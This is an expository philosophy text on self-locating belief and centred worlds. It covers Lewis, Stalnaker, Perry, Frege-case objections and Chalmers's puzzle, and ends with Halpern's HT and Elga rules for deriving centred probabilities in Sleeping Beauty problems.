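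Causal decision theory, which Lewis defended two years later, is a rival to Jeffrey's formula. On this theory, an option's value depends on what it would bring about, not on what it would be evidence for. The theory also needs centred worlds in place of uncentred ones. Lingens would have to weigh the hypothesis "if I went down, I would get out", which is true for the man at Stanford and false for the man at Widener, even when both men are in the same world. With credence 0.7 in that hypothesis, he again gets a value of 0.7 for going down.

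### Stalnaker's account of rational action

Lewis uses the example against an argument by Stalnaker, who had claimed in a 1976 paper that sets of worlds are the right objects for beliefs and desires in a theory of rational action. Stalnaker describes a rational agent as someone who sees alternative possible futures, one of which will become actual, depending partly on what the agent does. Desires rank these alternatives, and beliefs determine which of them are relevant or how probable they are. Stalnaker concludes that two objects of belief are the same if they don't differ on any of the agent's alternatives. That makes sets of alternatives natural objects of belief, because a set only divides alternatives into those it contains and those it leaves out.

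Lewis accepts all of this except the assumption that the alternatives are always whole worlds. Cases 1 and 3 are both among Lingens's alternatives, and he has good reason to care which of them is actual. By Stalnaker's test, "I am the Stanford amnesiac" and "there is an amnesiac lost at Stanford" are different objects of belief, because in case 3 the first is false and the second is true. The difference disappears if we replace each of them with the set of worlds in which it is true of somebody.

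The argument is effective because it needs no independent theory of belief. It applies Stalnaker's description of what beliefs and desires are for to an agent who is choosing. Lewis also says that Stalnaker was not considering the choice between propositions and properties when he wrote the paper, so the argument exposes a gap in Stalnaker's description more than a mistake. To fill the gap and keep sets of worlds, Stalnaker would have to show that cases 1 and 3 belong to different worlds, as he says the gods' two positions do.

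### Evidence from the senses

Lewis says in the same passage that an agent's probabilities change under the impact of perception. This gives a second reason for using centred worlds, because what we learn from perception seems to be centred. Schwarz (2026), in *Integrating centred information*, gives the example of looking at a wall. His visual system conveys to him that there is a red wall about a metre ahead, not that Wolfgang Schwarz is about a metre from a red wall at 12:04 UTC on 22 January 2026. If he had been unsure who he was or what time it was, looking at the wall would not have helped, because the output of photoreceptors, the light-sensitive cells in the eye, does not depend on where or when light strikes them.

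Conditionalizing on some evidence E requires a value for P(E), so E must be a set of points in the probability space. "There is a red wall ahead" is not a set of worlds. The similar uncentred proposition that somebody at some time has a red wall ahead is true in almost any world we would take seriously, so learning it would rule out almost none of them.

Lingens's case shows what credences about worlds alone leave out. Suppose he has read that the amnesiac at Stanford is facing a white wall and the one at Widener is facing a red wall. He looks up and sees red. This rules out cases 1, 2, 5 and 6, and his credence in each of the other four rises from 0.075 to 0.25. Every row of the table still totals 0.25, so his credences about what kind of world he lives in have not changed. But he should now go up, when a moment ago he should have gone down. A more detailed description, such as "an amnesiac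 who has exactly these experiences is facing a red wall", would not help if he had already read that too.

In *The tyranny of the objective*, Schwarz concludes more generally that all ordinary information and belief are perspectival. Even in science, he says, we find out about our solar system and the organisms on our planet. Someone who sees that it is raining also comes to know that it rains somewhere in the history of the world, but this belief is unusual and derived from the centred one. The example of the wall does not by itself establish a conclusion this general. A chemist's evidence may consist of centred observations of her instruments, while the hypothesis she is testing, about the atomic number of lead, is uncentred. Still, centred evidence is enough reason to choose a space of centred possibilities, because the space has to contain the evidence as well as the hypotheses.

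It does not follow that people should accept exactly what their senses convey. When Schwarz holds a pencil in front of his eyes, the visual information might be that there is a pencil about 5 cm ahead, but he comes to believe that it is 5 cm in front of his eyes. He imagines a person whose eyes are in different places and connected to the brain by radio. One eye signals a red wall and the other a snowy mountain, and the person can't simply combine the two signals into one description of what is ahead. Ordinary people face a mild form of the same problem, because their eyes are a few centimetres apart and they hear thunder after they see the lightning.

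One solution is to give each possibility several centres, with a marker for each eye and each ear. Schwarz is wary of this because standard versions of Bayesian epistemology and decision theory have no obvious place for the extra centres. He prefers to keep one centre and say that the person learns something like "red wall ahead of my left eye" instead of "red wall ahead". That is still a centred proposition, since "my" refers to the individual at the centre. The difficulty is therefore about which centred proposition a person should learn from a sensation, and is no reason to go back to sets of worlds.

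### What the change of space leaves open

Shaw, in *De se belief and rational choice*, disputes Lewis's claim that the rest of decision theory can stay as it is. He argues that the standard theory fails in special cases such as Sleeping Beauty, where the rational choice sometimes does not depend on the agent's credences about who they are or what time it is.

The amnesiacs suggest how a choice could be independent of such credences. Suppose that Lingens cares only about how many men get out, and is certain that the other man will choose exactly as he does. Whether he goes up or down, the other man does the same and one of them gets out. By Jeffrey's formula each option is therefore worth 1, whether his credence in being at Stanford is 0.7 or 0.2. A causal decision theorist would treat the other man's choice as fixed and still tell Lingens to go down if his credence were 0.7. The example shows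 that an agent with centred credences may have to think about choices made at other centres, though not that the standard theory fails, since both versions of it give an answer. Beauty is in the same position if the coin lands tails, because she then wakes twice with the same evidence.

Lewis also doesn't explain in this passage where the centred probabilities come from. The 0.7 in the example was an assumption. Adding up the probabilities of the centres in a world gives the probability of that world, but the probabilities of worlds don't determine those of their centres. If each row totals 0.25, the credence in being at Stanford can still be anything from 0 to 1. The two formulas don't imply that Lingens should divide his credence equally if he knows only that he is one of the two men. Philosophers disagree about whether to derive centred probabilities from those of worlds by a special rule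 or, as Schwarz prefers, to begin with centred ones.

The passage also contains no rule for changing the probabilities as time passes. Schwarz, in *Lewis on updating and self-location*, says that papers on Sleeping Beauty nearly always quote it, usually to show that Lewis thought ordinary conditionalization was the right rule for centred credences. Schwarz thinks this reading is too quick. Conditionalization rather obviously works badly for beliefs about the time, and Lewis was writing about decision theory, which may not include any rule for revising beliefs. Jeffrey, for example, was ambivalent about such rules. Elsewhere Lewis was sceptical that conditionalization was the only rational way to change one's mind, and in a 1996 footnote he allowed that credences about the time might change in some other way. The only source of change he mentions in 1979 is perception, but his insomniac should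 grow more confident that it is past midnight even if he sees and hears nothing new.

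## Keeping uncentred worlds: objections and replies

Several philosophers think that Lewis gave up uncentred propositions too soon. Someone who assigns credence only to uncentred propositions doesn't have to explain where centred probabilities come from or how they change over time. Stalnaker has done the most to show how one could keep uncentred propositions, starting from his objection that Lewis's two gods do not know which world is actual.

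### Worlds that differ only in who is who

In the world W, one of the gods, Castor, lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other, Pollux, lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts. In the world V they have traded places, and each has everything the other had in W, including his mountain, what he throws down and his thoughts. Any description that uses no names fits both worlds or neither. Haecceitism is the view that two such worlds can still be different possibilities, which differ only in which individual is which. A haecceitist can say that Castor does not know whether W or V is actual. He is then ignorant about the world, so he does not know every true uncentred proposition, although Lewis's argument requires that he does.

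Lewis answered that accepting V makes no difference. A god who learned that the actual world was W would still have two mountains to choose from, because W contains both. If both worlds are possible, a god could be in any of four positions:

| | Castor at the centre | Pollux at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| W | tallest mountain | coldest mountain |
| V | coldest mountain | tallest mountain |

Suppose that Castor is 70% confident that he lives on the tallest mountain and thinks worlds W and V equally likely whichever mountain is his. The two "tallest" positions then get 0.35 each and the two "coldest" positions 0.15 each. If he learns that the world is W, he eliminates the two positions in V and divides the rest by 0.5, so he is still 70% confident that he lives on the tallest mountain.

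To keep uncentred worlds, one has to deny that Castor could be in this state of mind. If he is certain that he is Castor, only the left-hand column remains, and each world contains just one position for him. A credence of 0.7 in W is then a credence of 0.7 in living on the tallest mountain. The same assumption about Pollux leaves the right-hand column, in which W puts him on the coldest mountain. If both gods are 70% confident of living on the tallest mountain, their credences in the two models are:

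| | Castor's credences | Pollux's credences |
|---|---|---|
| Centred model, with W alone | (W, Castor) 0.7; (W, Pollux) 0.3 | (W, Castor) 0.7; (W, Pollux) 0.3 |
| Uncentred model, with W and V | W 0.7; V 0.3 | W 0.3; V 0.7 |

The gods share one state of mind in the centred model, but in the uncentred model they hold opposite opinions about which world is actual, even though their experiences match and they have the same evidence.

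Weber, in *Being at the Centre*, points out that wherever Lewis would use two centres in one world, the haecceitist can use two qualitatively identical worlds that differ in where the subject is. Every belief state in one model has exactly one counterpart in the other. The uncentred version, which Weber calls Indexical Russellianism, assumes that everyone is always certain who they are and what time it is, in a sense that does not depend on names, descriptions or clocks. It also makes these beliefs private, since only Pollux can have beliefs of this kind about Pollux. As a result, not even a god could know every truth. This privacy defeats the usual reason for wanting uncentred contents, which is that they let a hearer come to believe exactly what a speaker believes.

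### Stalnaker's later account

Stalnaker's own view, which he set out in books of 2008 and 2014, does not require anyone to be certain of their own identity. Schwarz reconstructs it from an example. When Lingens says "I am sad", Stalnaker wants him to express a belief that his hearer can acquire and that Lingens can keep until tomorrow, when he would put it as "I was sad yesterday". The set of uncentred worlds in which Lingens is sad can be the content of such a belief. But suppose Lingens thinks he is Gustav Lauben. Then in the worlds he considers possible, Lauben is the one speaking and Lauben is sad. Stalnaker says that Lingens then expresses the belief that the person producing this very utterance is sad. That belief is still uncentred, because whether the person producing that particular utterance is sad depends only on which world is actual.

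Stalnaker treats Sleeping Beauty's uncertainty about the day in the same way. Her thoughts on Monday and Tuesday may feel the same, but they are different events, and when she wakes she can wonder on which day her current thought occurs. So Stalnaker needs three worlds instead of two: heads, tails with this thought on Monday, and tails with this thought on Tuesday. These match the centres H1, T1 and T2 one for one, so Beauty still has to decide how to divide her credence between the two tails worlds.

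Stalnaker nevertheless uses centred worlds to describe a whole state of belief. In each world that a believer considers possible, a centre marks who and when she takes herself to be. He denies that her beliefs can ever leave open two centres in the same world. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* states this as a formal constraint. Leaving times aside, if a person's beliefs are compatible with being c2 in world x and with being c3 in x, then c2 = c3.

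The constraint allows a god to leave open at most one entry in each row of the table of four positions. He may leave open the left-hand column and wonder which mountain is his. He may instead leave open the two "tallest" entries, in which case he knows his mountain but not whether he is Castor or Pollux. To be unsure of both, he needs four worlds, which also differ over which god is having this very thought. He can't leave open the whole top row, although Lewis described him as doing so. On this view Lewis's gods are impossible, and the paper treats that as a plausible result.

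The account works well in simple cases. Suppose Lingens, still lost in the library, feels hungry. He thinks he could be either Lingens in the actual world, where Lingens is hungry, or Perry in another world, where Perry is hungry and Lingens has recently eaten. "I am hungry" is true at both positions, but "Lingens is hungry" is true at only one, so he believes that he is hungry but not that Lingens is.

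Reports about beliefs cause more trouble for Stalnaker, who accepts that if someone lacks a belief, he believes that he lacks it. Lingens does not believe that Lingens is not hungry, since in one of his two possibilities Lingens is hungry. But in the other, a well-fed Lingens knows who he is and does believe that Lingens is not hungry. So the real Lingens does not believe that Lingens lacks this belief, and the principle fails. It holds in a language that has the word "I" but no names. Stalnaker could also keep the principle by treating names as disguised descriptions, though that raises other difficulties.

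Schwarz's main objection concerns belief. The information in any set of centred worlds has two parts: which worlds it leaves open, and where one is if a given one of them is actual. If a person can leave open only one centre per world, they can never be unsure about the second part or learn anything about it. Suppose two ideal reasoners, A and B, begin with no evidence and end up knowing everything, including their own positions in the world w. A ends with the single possibility (w, t, A), and B with (w, t, B). A can never have left open B's position, because she would then have had two positions open in w. So A had ruled out being B in w before she had any evidence, while B had left that possibility open.

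Stalnaker answers that centres only link a believer to the worlds she has in mind, and are not themselves possibilities she could have an opinion about. He could add that minds without any evidence are science fiction. Schwarz replies that this fiction is central to the attractive versions of Bayesian epistemology, which start from credences somebody could have before getting any evidence.

The account also leaves some choices unexplained. Suppose two friends want to meet, and both know that one of them must turn left and the other right. They have the same relevant uncentred beliefs and desires, but they turn different ways. Under standard decision theory, people with the same beliefs, desires and options should make the same choice. Stalnaker could say that the links differ, but then a choice depends on something besides what the agent believes and wants. Schwarz finds that Stalnaker hardly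 discusses the problem.

Weber makes a similar point with a version of the example in which each god knows everything, including which mountain is his. The content of both gods' beliefs is then the set containing only W, yet one believes he is on the tallest mountain and the other believes he is on the coldest. V cannot explain this difference, because the gods have no ignorance for it to represent. Stalnaker can point to the different centres in their belief states, but the centres then play the role that Lewis gave to content. Weber also observes that most of us should leave open several positions for ourselves within one world, since we give some credence to universes that are symmetrical or in which history repeats for ever.

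Stalnaker favours uncentred contents mainly because they allow a simple account of communication and agreement. If Lingens's belief that he is sad is centred, a hearer who acquired the same belief would think that he himself was sad. Weber proposes instead that the hearer acquires a different centred belief, that the person talking to him is sad. Schwarz also favours changing the model of communication. He compares communication to the way the brain combines information from the two eyes, where saying that the eyes convey uncentred information would be an unappealing solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another approach, in which beliefs can be centred but people communicate only uncentred contents. This works only if, for every self-locating belief, there is an uncentred content that the believer is certain is equivalent to it.

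Caie and Ninan (2025), in *First-Person Propositions*, argue that the property view's problems with communication and agreement are much more serious than philosophers had appreciated, and they develop two versions of the rival view. But these problems concern how two people share a belief, so they are not a direct objection to using centred worlds for one person's credences.

### Perry's two objects

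Perry keeps uncentred propositions as what people believe, but adds to each belief the state by which the person believes it. A belief state resembles the sentence "I am making a mess", which expresses different propositions when different people say it. The state is a function from a believer's circumstances to an uncentred proposition. In Perry's circumstances it gives the proposition that Perry is making a mess, and in another shopper's, the proposition that she is. When Perry discovered in the supermarket that he was making the mess, he came to believe an old proposition by way of a new state, and need not have come to believe any new proposition. The new state explains why he stopped.

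With two objects, Perry can explain agreement and action separately. The hikers John and David agree because they believe the same proposition about the bear, and they behave differently because they are in different states. Two people who each discover that their own trousers are on fire behave alike because they share a state, though they believe different propositions. Lewis granted that this scheme worked as well as his, and Ninan (2019), in *De Se Attitudes and Action*, also thinks the two views are close. Both explain action by psychological properties that do not consist in a relation to an uncentred proposition, but only Lewis identifies these properties with beliefs.

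Perry's scheme is harder to apply to degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gennaro, who looks into a mirror, mistakes it for a window, and sees flames creeping up a trouser leg. Suppose his credence is 0.99 that "that guy's trousers are on fire" and 0.01 that "my trousers are on fire". In his circumstances, both belief states correspond to the same proposition, that Gennaro's trousers are on fire. A probability function assigns only one number to each proposition, so Perry cannot assign Gennaro's credences to propositions alone.

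A follower of Perry could attach credences to pairs of a belief state and a proposition. Weber thinks that this gives up a benefit, because sets of worlds, centred or not, already have the structure that probabilities need, while such pairs do not already have it. It would be better to take each state and collect the circumstances in which it would give a true belief. For "I am making a mess", these are all the triples (w, t, i) such that i is making a mess at t in w. Lewis would represent the belief with the same set. A follower of Perry can therefore define credences on Lewis's space and still hold that the things people believe are uncentred.

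### Are these only Frege cases?

Several philosophers think that the standard examples are ordinary instances of Frege's puzzle. Ruth Millikan said so in 1990, and Michael Devitt, Ofra Magidor, and Cappelen and Dever have argued along the same lines. Cappelen and Dever support this with a parallel story about a shopper who fails to realise that Clark Kent is Superman. Perry asked which uncentred proposition he came to believe when he realised he was making a mess. It is just as hard to say what the shopper in their story came to believe about Superman, given that she already believed it about Clark Kent.

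Ninan agrees that the messy shopper raises no difficulty that Superman does not also raise. But he thinks the hikers reveal something the parallel misses, and he rebuilds their case to show it. A bear is chasing Al while Betty looks on. Both know who is who, so there is no mistaken identity to give rise to Frege's puzzle. Al believes "if I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", and he wants the bear to leave. From this alone, we predict that he will be motivated to roll up. We must therefore be relying on the generalisation that anybody with that belief and that desire will, other things being equal, be motivated to roll up.

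Suppose that the content of Al's belief is an uncentred proposition that other people, including Betty, can also believe. Since the content has the same truth value for everyone, Betty's belief must be true exactly when Al's rolling up would make the bear leave. She might express it to Al as "if you roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", or as "if Al rolls up", or "if the man in the red hat rolls up". The belief would not move her to roll up herself on any of these versions, so the generalisation is false. If the content is instead the property of being someone whose rolling up would make the bear leave, Betty shares Al's belief only if she thinks that her own rolling up would work, and the generalisation holds.

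Ninan then tries to run the same argument without a self-locating belief. Carl and Diane both want to visit Mark Twain's grave. Carl thinks that Mark Twain is buried in Elmira, so he is motivated to go there. Diane does not know that Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens were the same man. She thinks that Clemens is buried in Elmira and Twain in Poughkeepsie, so she is motivated to go to Poughkeepsie. If her belief about Clemens counts as the same belief as Carl's, the generalisation about going to Elmira fails as well. But we can deny that it is the same belief, an option we do not have in Betty's case. We can say that Diane would share Carl's belief only if she had one that she could express as "Mark Twain is buried in Elmira", and then she would be motivated to go to Elmira.

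Ninan suggests that the real difference between self-locating beliefs and others is that, for many self-locating beliefs, nobody else can have a belief that is true in the same circumstances and motivates in the same way, whereas for any other belief somebody else can. He presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and it depends on his assumption that people can share the contents of their beliefs. Frege held that the contents of first-person thoughts are private, so his followers can reject the argument by denying that assumption.

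Cappelen and Dever have a different explanation of why people act differently. Suppose Mike's trousers are on fire, and he and his friend Andy both know it and want Mike to drop to the ground and roll. Mike can do this directly, while Andy can only shout at him. Cappelen and Dever say the two men differ in ability, not in belief. They also imagine a god who can close a door just by thinking "the door is closed". This god acts on purpose but seems to need no beliefs about himself.

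They could answer Ninan in a similar way, by restricting the generalisation to people who are able to make Al roll up directly, which Betty is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Torre questions whether one can fully explain an action without using a self-locating representation, and Ninan questions whether this strategy covers every kind of human action. The example of the god who closes doors shows at most that some conceivable agents could act without self-locating beliefs, and human beings may still need them.

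Ability does not explain whether the amnesiac should go up or down. Two men who differ only in how confident they are of being at Stanford can both use the stairs, but one should go down and the other up. Cappelen and Dever would have to claim instead that this is a Frege case. But a theory that uses sets of worlds cannot represent someone's ignorance of his own place in a single world, although it can represent ignorance about Superman.

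A theory with finer-grained contents might do better. Some philosophers hold that people believe propositions under guises, or ways of thinking of the things involved, so that Perry believed a proposition about himself under one guise but not under another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the first-person guise would still differ from any description and from the guise of "that man", and that a belief under it would still be distinctive. Shaw (2019) denies that a theory that solved Frege's puzzle would carry over to self-location.

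### Two complaints about centred contents

Other critics agree that whole worlds are too coarse but object to what Lewis put in their place. Markie and Daniel Nolan raised a difficulty about worlds where the person with the attitude does not exist, and Turner defends Lewis against it. The difficulty affects desires as well as beliefs. A man whom Turner calls Sadsack wants not to exist. Many worlds would satisfy him, but he does not have the property of non-existence in any of them.

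Turner's solution uses Kit Fine's distinction between truth *in* a world and truth *at* a world. A proposition is true *in* a world if it exists there and describes that world correctly from the inside. It is true *at* a world if it describes that world correctly from the outside, whether or not it exists there. Turner extends this to properties. Combining a person with a property gives a proposition. For example, combining Sadsack with non-existence gives the proposition that Sadsack does not exist. The person has the property at a world just when that proposition is true at the world. Sadsack therefore has non-existence at every world that lacks him, and these are the worlds that satisfy his desire. At every peaceful world, including those where he was never born, someone who wishes for world peace has the property of being such that there is world peace. This is because combining that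 property with any person gives the same proposition, that there is world peace.

The repair uses uncentred propositions to explain how an attitude fits a world, so properties do not replace them altogether. This matters less for credences, because nobody who is assigning credences needs to leave open the possibility that she does not exist now. Every position she considers therefore has someone in it. Even a person who expects to die tomorrow can represent this with worlds centred on herself today.

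David Chalmers objects that centred worlds are still too coarse. His example derives from one of David Austin's, in which a man, Smith, looks down two tubes, one for each eye, and sees what look like two red dots. He is seeing a single dot twice, but he can't tell how the tubes are arranged, so he wonders whether this dot is that one. Schwarz treats this as an ordinary Frege case. Smith leaves open some positions in which the dot he sees with his left eye is the dot he sees with his right, and others in which they are different dots. Austin tried to block this reply by adding that Smith may have a condition that makes sensations from one side of the body seem to come from the other. The reply still works, because Smith can then think of "the eye that seems to me to be my left eye".

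Chalmers's own version, from 2011, is harder. Fred also looks down two tubes and has a perfectly symmetrical experience of two red balls. He knows everything about the world, including that one ball is orange, and he knows who he is and what time it is, so only one centred world remains open to him. Yet Chalmers thinks that when Fred entertains the thought "that is red and that is orange", his credence in it should be 0.5. If so, the object of that credence cannot be a set of centred worlds, because every such set has probability 0 or 1 for Fred. The argument has the same form as Lewis's argument about the gods, with centred worlds in place of uncentred ones.

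Schwarz doubts that the story is coherent. If one ball appears on Fred's left, or if he attends to one before the other, he can tell which ball that is from what he knows about the world and himself. If he has no way to distinguish them, it is unclear how each "that" could pick out one particular ball, and then he has no definite thought to be unsure about.

In the comments on Schwarz's post, a reader who appears to be Chalmers answered that "left" and "right" themselves depend on mentally pointing in two directions. A subject with a symmetrical brain in a symmetrical universe could refer to each ball by a separate act of pointing and still not know which was red. Schwarz granted that, if minds work like this, credences over centred worlds may leave something out, but he asked whether the extra uncertainty would ever affect what the subject did. The reader replied that someone who wanted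 a red ball, and was no longer uncertain, would confidently reach with one hand or the other.

Schwarz had already explained that he asks about action because new points in the space of possibilities have to help credences do their job. Anyone can stipulate that Fred has a credence of 0.5 in the moon, but this is no reason to add the moon to the space. If the two-tubes case is coherent, the answer about reaching for a ball seems to meet that requirement, and Weber allows that centred worlds may need a further coordinate for experiences. The objection still doesn't help anyone who wants to return to whole worlds, since it calls for more points, not fewer.

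### Three claims to keep apart

People who argue about Lewis's paper often treat three claims as one. The first is that self-locating beliefs are a distinctive kind and help explain action in a way that other beliefs cannot. The second is that their contents are centred. The third is that credences must be defined on a space with a separate point for each position a person might occupy.

Perry accepts the first claim and rejects the second, and he can still accept the third if credences attach to belief states. One can also accept the second without the third. Weber mentions Michael Titelbaum's suggestion that Bayesians could assign credences to sentences and take no position on what contents are. Those who see only Frege cases reject the first claim, but that gives them no reason to return to sets of worlds. If "I am at Stanford" and "the Stanford amnesiac is at Stanford" differ as "Hesperus"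 and "Phosphorus" do, credences still need objects fine-grained enough to distinguish them. The haecceitist does reject the third claim, but must then accept one extra world for each position that Lewis would have marked with a centre.

The third claim is the one that matters for assigning credences, and the choice between going up and going down supports it without any premise about what contents are. Schwarz holds the stronger view that ordinary information is already centred. In *The tyranny of the objective*, he argues against philosophers who think that all genuine content is objective, among them Stalnaker, Magidor, and Cappelen and Dever. He also argues against those who accept self-locating information but treat it as a special case, with special rules for combining it with ordinary information. If he is right, one should start with probabilities for centred worlds and add them up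 to get probabilities for whole worlds. Those who treat self-location as a special case start with probabilities for whole worlds and need a rule for getting from these to probabilities for the centres.

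## Two ways to get centred probabilities from uncentred ones

A problem in probability usually gives probabilities for whole histories. If we know that a coin is fair and what the experimenters will do after each result, we know how likely each course of the experiment is. A person in the middle of the experiment also needs probabilities for the positions she might now be in. In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (2018; first version 2004), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern asks how to get the second kind of probability from the first. He says that in many applications it is more natural to begin with probabilities for uncentred worlds.

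Computer scientists encountered this problem before philosophers took up Sleeping Beauty. They study what information a program has while it is running, so they normally treat a statement as true or false at a moment in a history, and the machines may not share a clock. Halpern and Tuttle (1993), in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, proposed one of the two rules that this section derives. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* explains that ordinary conditioning does not apply because an agent's information is a set of moments, but the given probabilities belong to histories.

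### Runs and points

Halpern describes a situation as a system of one or more agents that changes over time. At each moment every agent has a local state, which contains all the information available to it. A poker player's local state might include his cards, the bets so far and what he knows about the other players' habits. Anything else that matters, such as the day of the week or the result of a coin toss, goes into the state of the environment. A run is one complete history of the system, formally a function that gives the state of every agent and of the environment at times 0, 1, 2 and so on. A point is a run together with a time, written (r, m).

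A run corresponds to an uncentred world, and a point to a centred world. Points have no marked individual, but this makes no difference when we ask about one agent who knows which agent it is. An agent cannot tell two points apart if its local state is the same at both. Its information set contains all the points it cannot tell apart from its current one. In the terms of the earlier sections, these are the centres that fit its evidence.

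Halpern's simplest model of Sleeping Beauty has two runs and leaves out the time she spends asleep:

| Run | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 (heads) | before the experiment | awake | after the experiment | |
| r2 (tails) | before the experiment | awake | awake | after the experiment |

Beauty's local state is the same at (r1, 1), (r2, 1) and (r2, 2), so these points make up her information set when she wakes. They correspond to the centres H1, T1 and T2.

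Halpern argues that the trouble arises because Beauty does not know the time. Economists who discussed such cases had concentrated on forgetting, but the same two runs also describe a woman who takes no drug and does not notice time passing. She hears that the experiment is over after one round if the coin lands heads, and after two if it lands tails. She forgets nothing, yet she faces the same question about the coin. A system is synchronous for an agent if any two points the agent cannot tell apart have the same time, so the agent always knows what time it is. Beauty's system is not synchronous, because her information set contains points at time 1 and at time 2.

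Beauty even has perfect recall in the model, the condition that an agent's present state records everything it has been through. Halpern tests for this by comparing the sequences of local states that lead up to the points an agent cannot tell apart, counting consecutive repeats of a state as one. All three of Beauty's points have the sequence "before, awake", so she passes, but only because the model leaves out her sleep. If it included a sleeping state, the sequence leading up to Tuesday would be longer than the one leading up to Monday, and she would fail.

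### An agent who knows the time

Halpern and Tuttle's rule for synchronous systems first assigns each point at time m the probability of its run. These probabilities add up to 1, because every run has exactly one point at time m. The rule then conditions on the information set.

In Halpern's example, Alice tosses two coins and sees both results. The first coin has a probability of 2/3 of landing heads, and the second is fair. Bob knows when each toss happens, but he learns how the first coin landed only after the second toss, and he does not learn how the second one landed. The tosses are independent, so there are four runs with these probabilities:

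| First coin | Second coin | Probability of the run |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 |
| heads | tails | 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 |
| tails | heads | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 |
| tails | tails | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 |

At time 1, just after the first toss, Bob's information set contains one point from each run. His credence that the first coin landed heads is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. If it landed heads, Alice has seen this, so her information set contains only the points on the first two runs. She divides each point's 1/3 by the total of 2/3, which gives each point a probability of 1/2. At time 2, Bob hears about the first coin and makes the same calculation with the time-2 points of the same runs. Alice has now seen both coins and gives probability 1 to a single point.

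This works because no run passes through the information set more than once. Each run that reaches the set therefore has exactly one point in it, so a conditional probability over these points is a conditional probability over runs.

### An agent who does not

One could try to keep this rule for Beauty by conditioning only on the points in her information set that have the correct time. Halpern says that this gives unintuitive results. On Monday, Beauty would consider (r1, 1) and (r2, 1) and give heads a credence of 1/2. On Tuesday, she would consider only (r2, 2) and be certain of tails. But she cannot tell Monday from Tuesday, so she cannot follow a rule that requires different credences on the two days.

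Suppose instead that we assign each of the three points the probability of its run. With a fair coin, the total is then 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2, but it must be 1. Halpern describes two ways to fix this. The HT approach divides the tails run's probability between its two points. The Elga approach assigns each point the full probability of its run, then rescales all three. For a coin of any bias, let b be the probability of the heads run, so that the tails run has probability 1 − b.

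On the HT approach, the one heads point gets b and the two tails points get 1 − b between them. Beauty's credence in heads on waking is therefore b, the same as before the experiment. Halpern and Tuttle gave a probability to the pair of tails points but none to either point alone, since nothing in the problem determines how likely it is to be time 1 rather than time 2. Someone who thinks the two tails points equally likely will give each (1 − b)/2.

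The Elga approach requires any two points on different runs to have the same relative probability as the runs themselves. Let x be the probability of the heads point. The runs have probabilities in the ratio b to 1 − b, so each tails point must have probability x(1 − b)/b. All three have to add up to 1:

x + 2x(1 − b)/b = 1

Multiplying by b gives x(2 − b) = b, so the heads point has probability b/(2 − b), and each tails point has probability (1 − b)/(2 − b). Halpern's text has a misprint here, with (r1, 1) instead of (r2, 1) for one of the tails points. Rescaling gives the same answer, because the full amounts add up to b + 2(1 − b) = 2 − b.

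| Probability of the heads run | Heads, HT approach | Heads, Elga approach | Each tails point, Elga approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

With a fair coin, the two rules give the two familiar answers to the puzzle, 1/2 and 1/3. Which one is right is still disputed. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends 1/2, while *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) argues for 1/3.

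### Any number of worlds and centres

Both rules extend to any finite set of worlds. Let P(w) be the probability of a world w before the agent takes account of where she might be in it, and let n(w) be the number of centres in w that fit her evidence. Both rules drop any world for which n(w) is 0. For the others:

HT credence in w = P(w) / (the sum of P(v) over every world v with at least one fitting centre)

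Elga credence in w = P(w) × n(w) / (the sum of P(v) × n(v) over every world v)

The HT approach therefore makes credence in a world proportional to P(w), and the Elga approach makes it proportional to P(w) times the number of fitting centres, with each fitting centre in w getting P(w) divided by the sum in the second formula. The first formula gives credences only for whole worlds. *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer 2015) states it in words as the "Halfer Rule", which sets the probabilities of worlds that the centred evidence rules out to 0, then rescales the rest so that they add up to 1 in the same ratios as before.

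Suppose experimenters will wake a volunteer once, twice or four times, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and that she can never tell one waking from another.

| World | Probability | Fitting centres | HT credence | Probability × centres | Elga credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one waking | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| two wakings | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| four wakings | 1/4 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |

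The products add up to 2, so each Elga credence is its product divided by 2. The single centre in the first world has a probability of 1/4, and each of the six others has 1/8. On the HT approach, the volunteer should think it most likely that she wakes only once, and on the Elga approach, that she wakes four times.

The sum of 2 is also the average number of wakings, weighted by the probabilities of the worlds. We can therefore get the Elga credence in a world by multiplying the HT credence by the number of its fitting centres and dividing by this average. This halves the credence in one waking, leaves the credence in two wakings unchanged, and doubles the credence in four.

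The adjustment can be very large. Halpern imagines a coin that lands heads with probability 0.99. Beauty wakes once if it lands heads and 9900 times if it lands tails. The HT approach leaves her credence in tails at 0.01. On the Elga approach, heads has a weight of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and tails has a weight of 0.01 × 9900 = 99, so her credence in tails is about 0.99.

The probability of heads stays the same under both rules if Beauty doesn't know whether the experimenters toss the coin on Sunday or wait until Monday evening. Halpern represents this case with four runs, two for heads and two for tails. Each heads run has one waking point and each tails run has two, so if the coin is fair, the heads runs together get 1/2 on the HT approach and 1/3 on the Elga approach, however likely Beauty thinks the early toss is.

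### When the two rules agree

Halpern's Lemma 3.1 states that the two approaches give the same probabilities if and only if the number of centres that fit the evidence is the same in every world that has positive probability and contains at least one such centre.

The calculation with averages shows why. If every live world has k fitting centres, the average is also k, so the Elga approach multiplies every HT credence by k/k = 1. Conversely, if the two approaches agree, each live world's number of fitting centres divided by the average must be 1, so every live world has the same number. To extend the result to individual centres, we also have to assume that the HT approach splits each world's probability evenly among its fitting centres.

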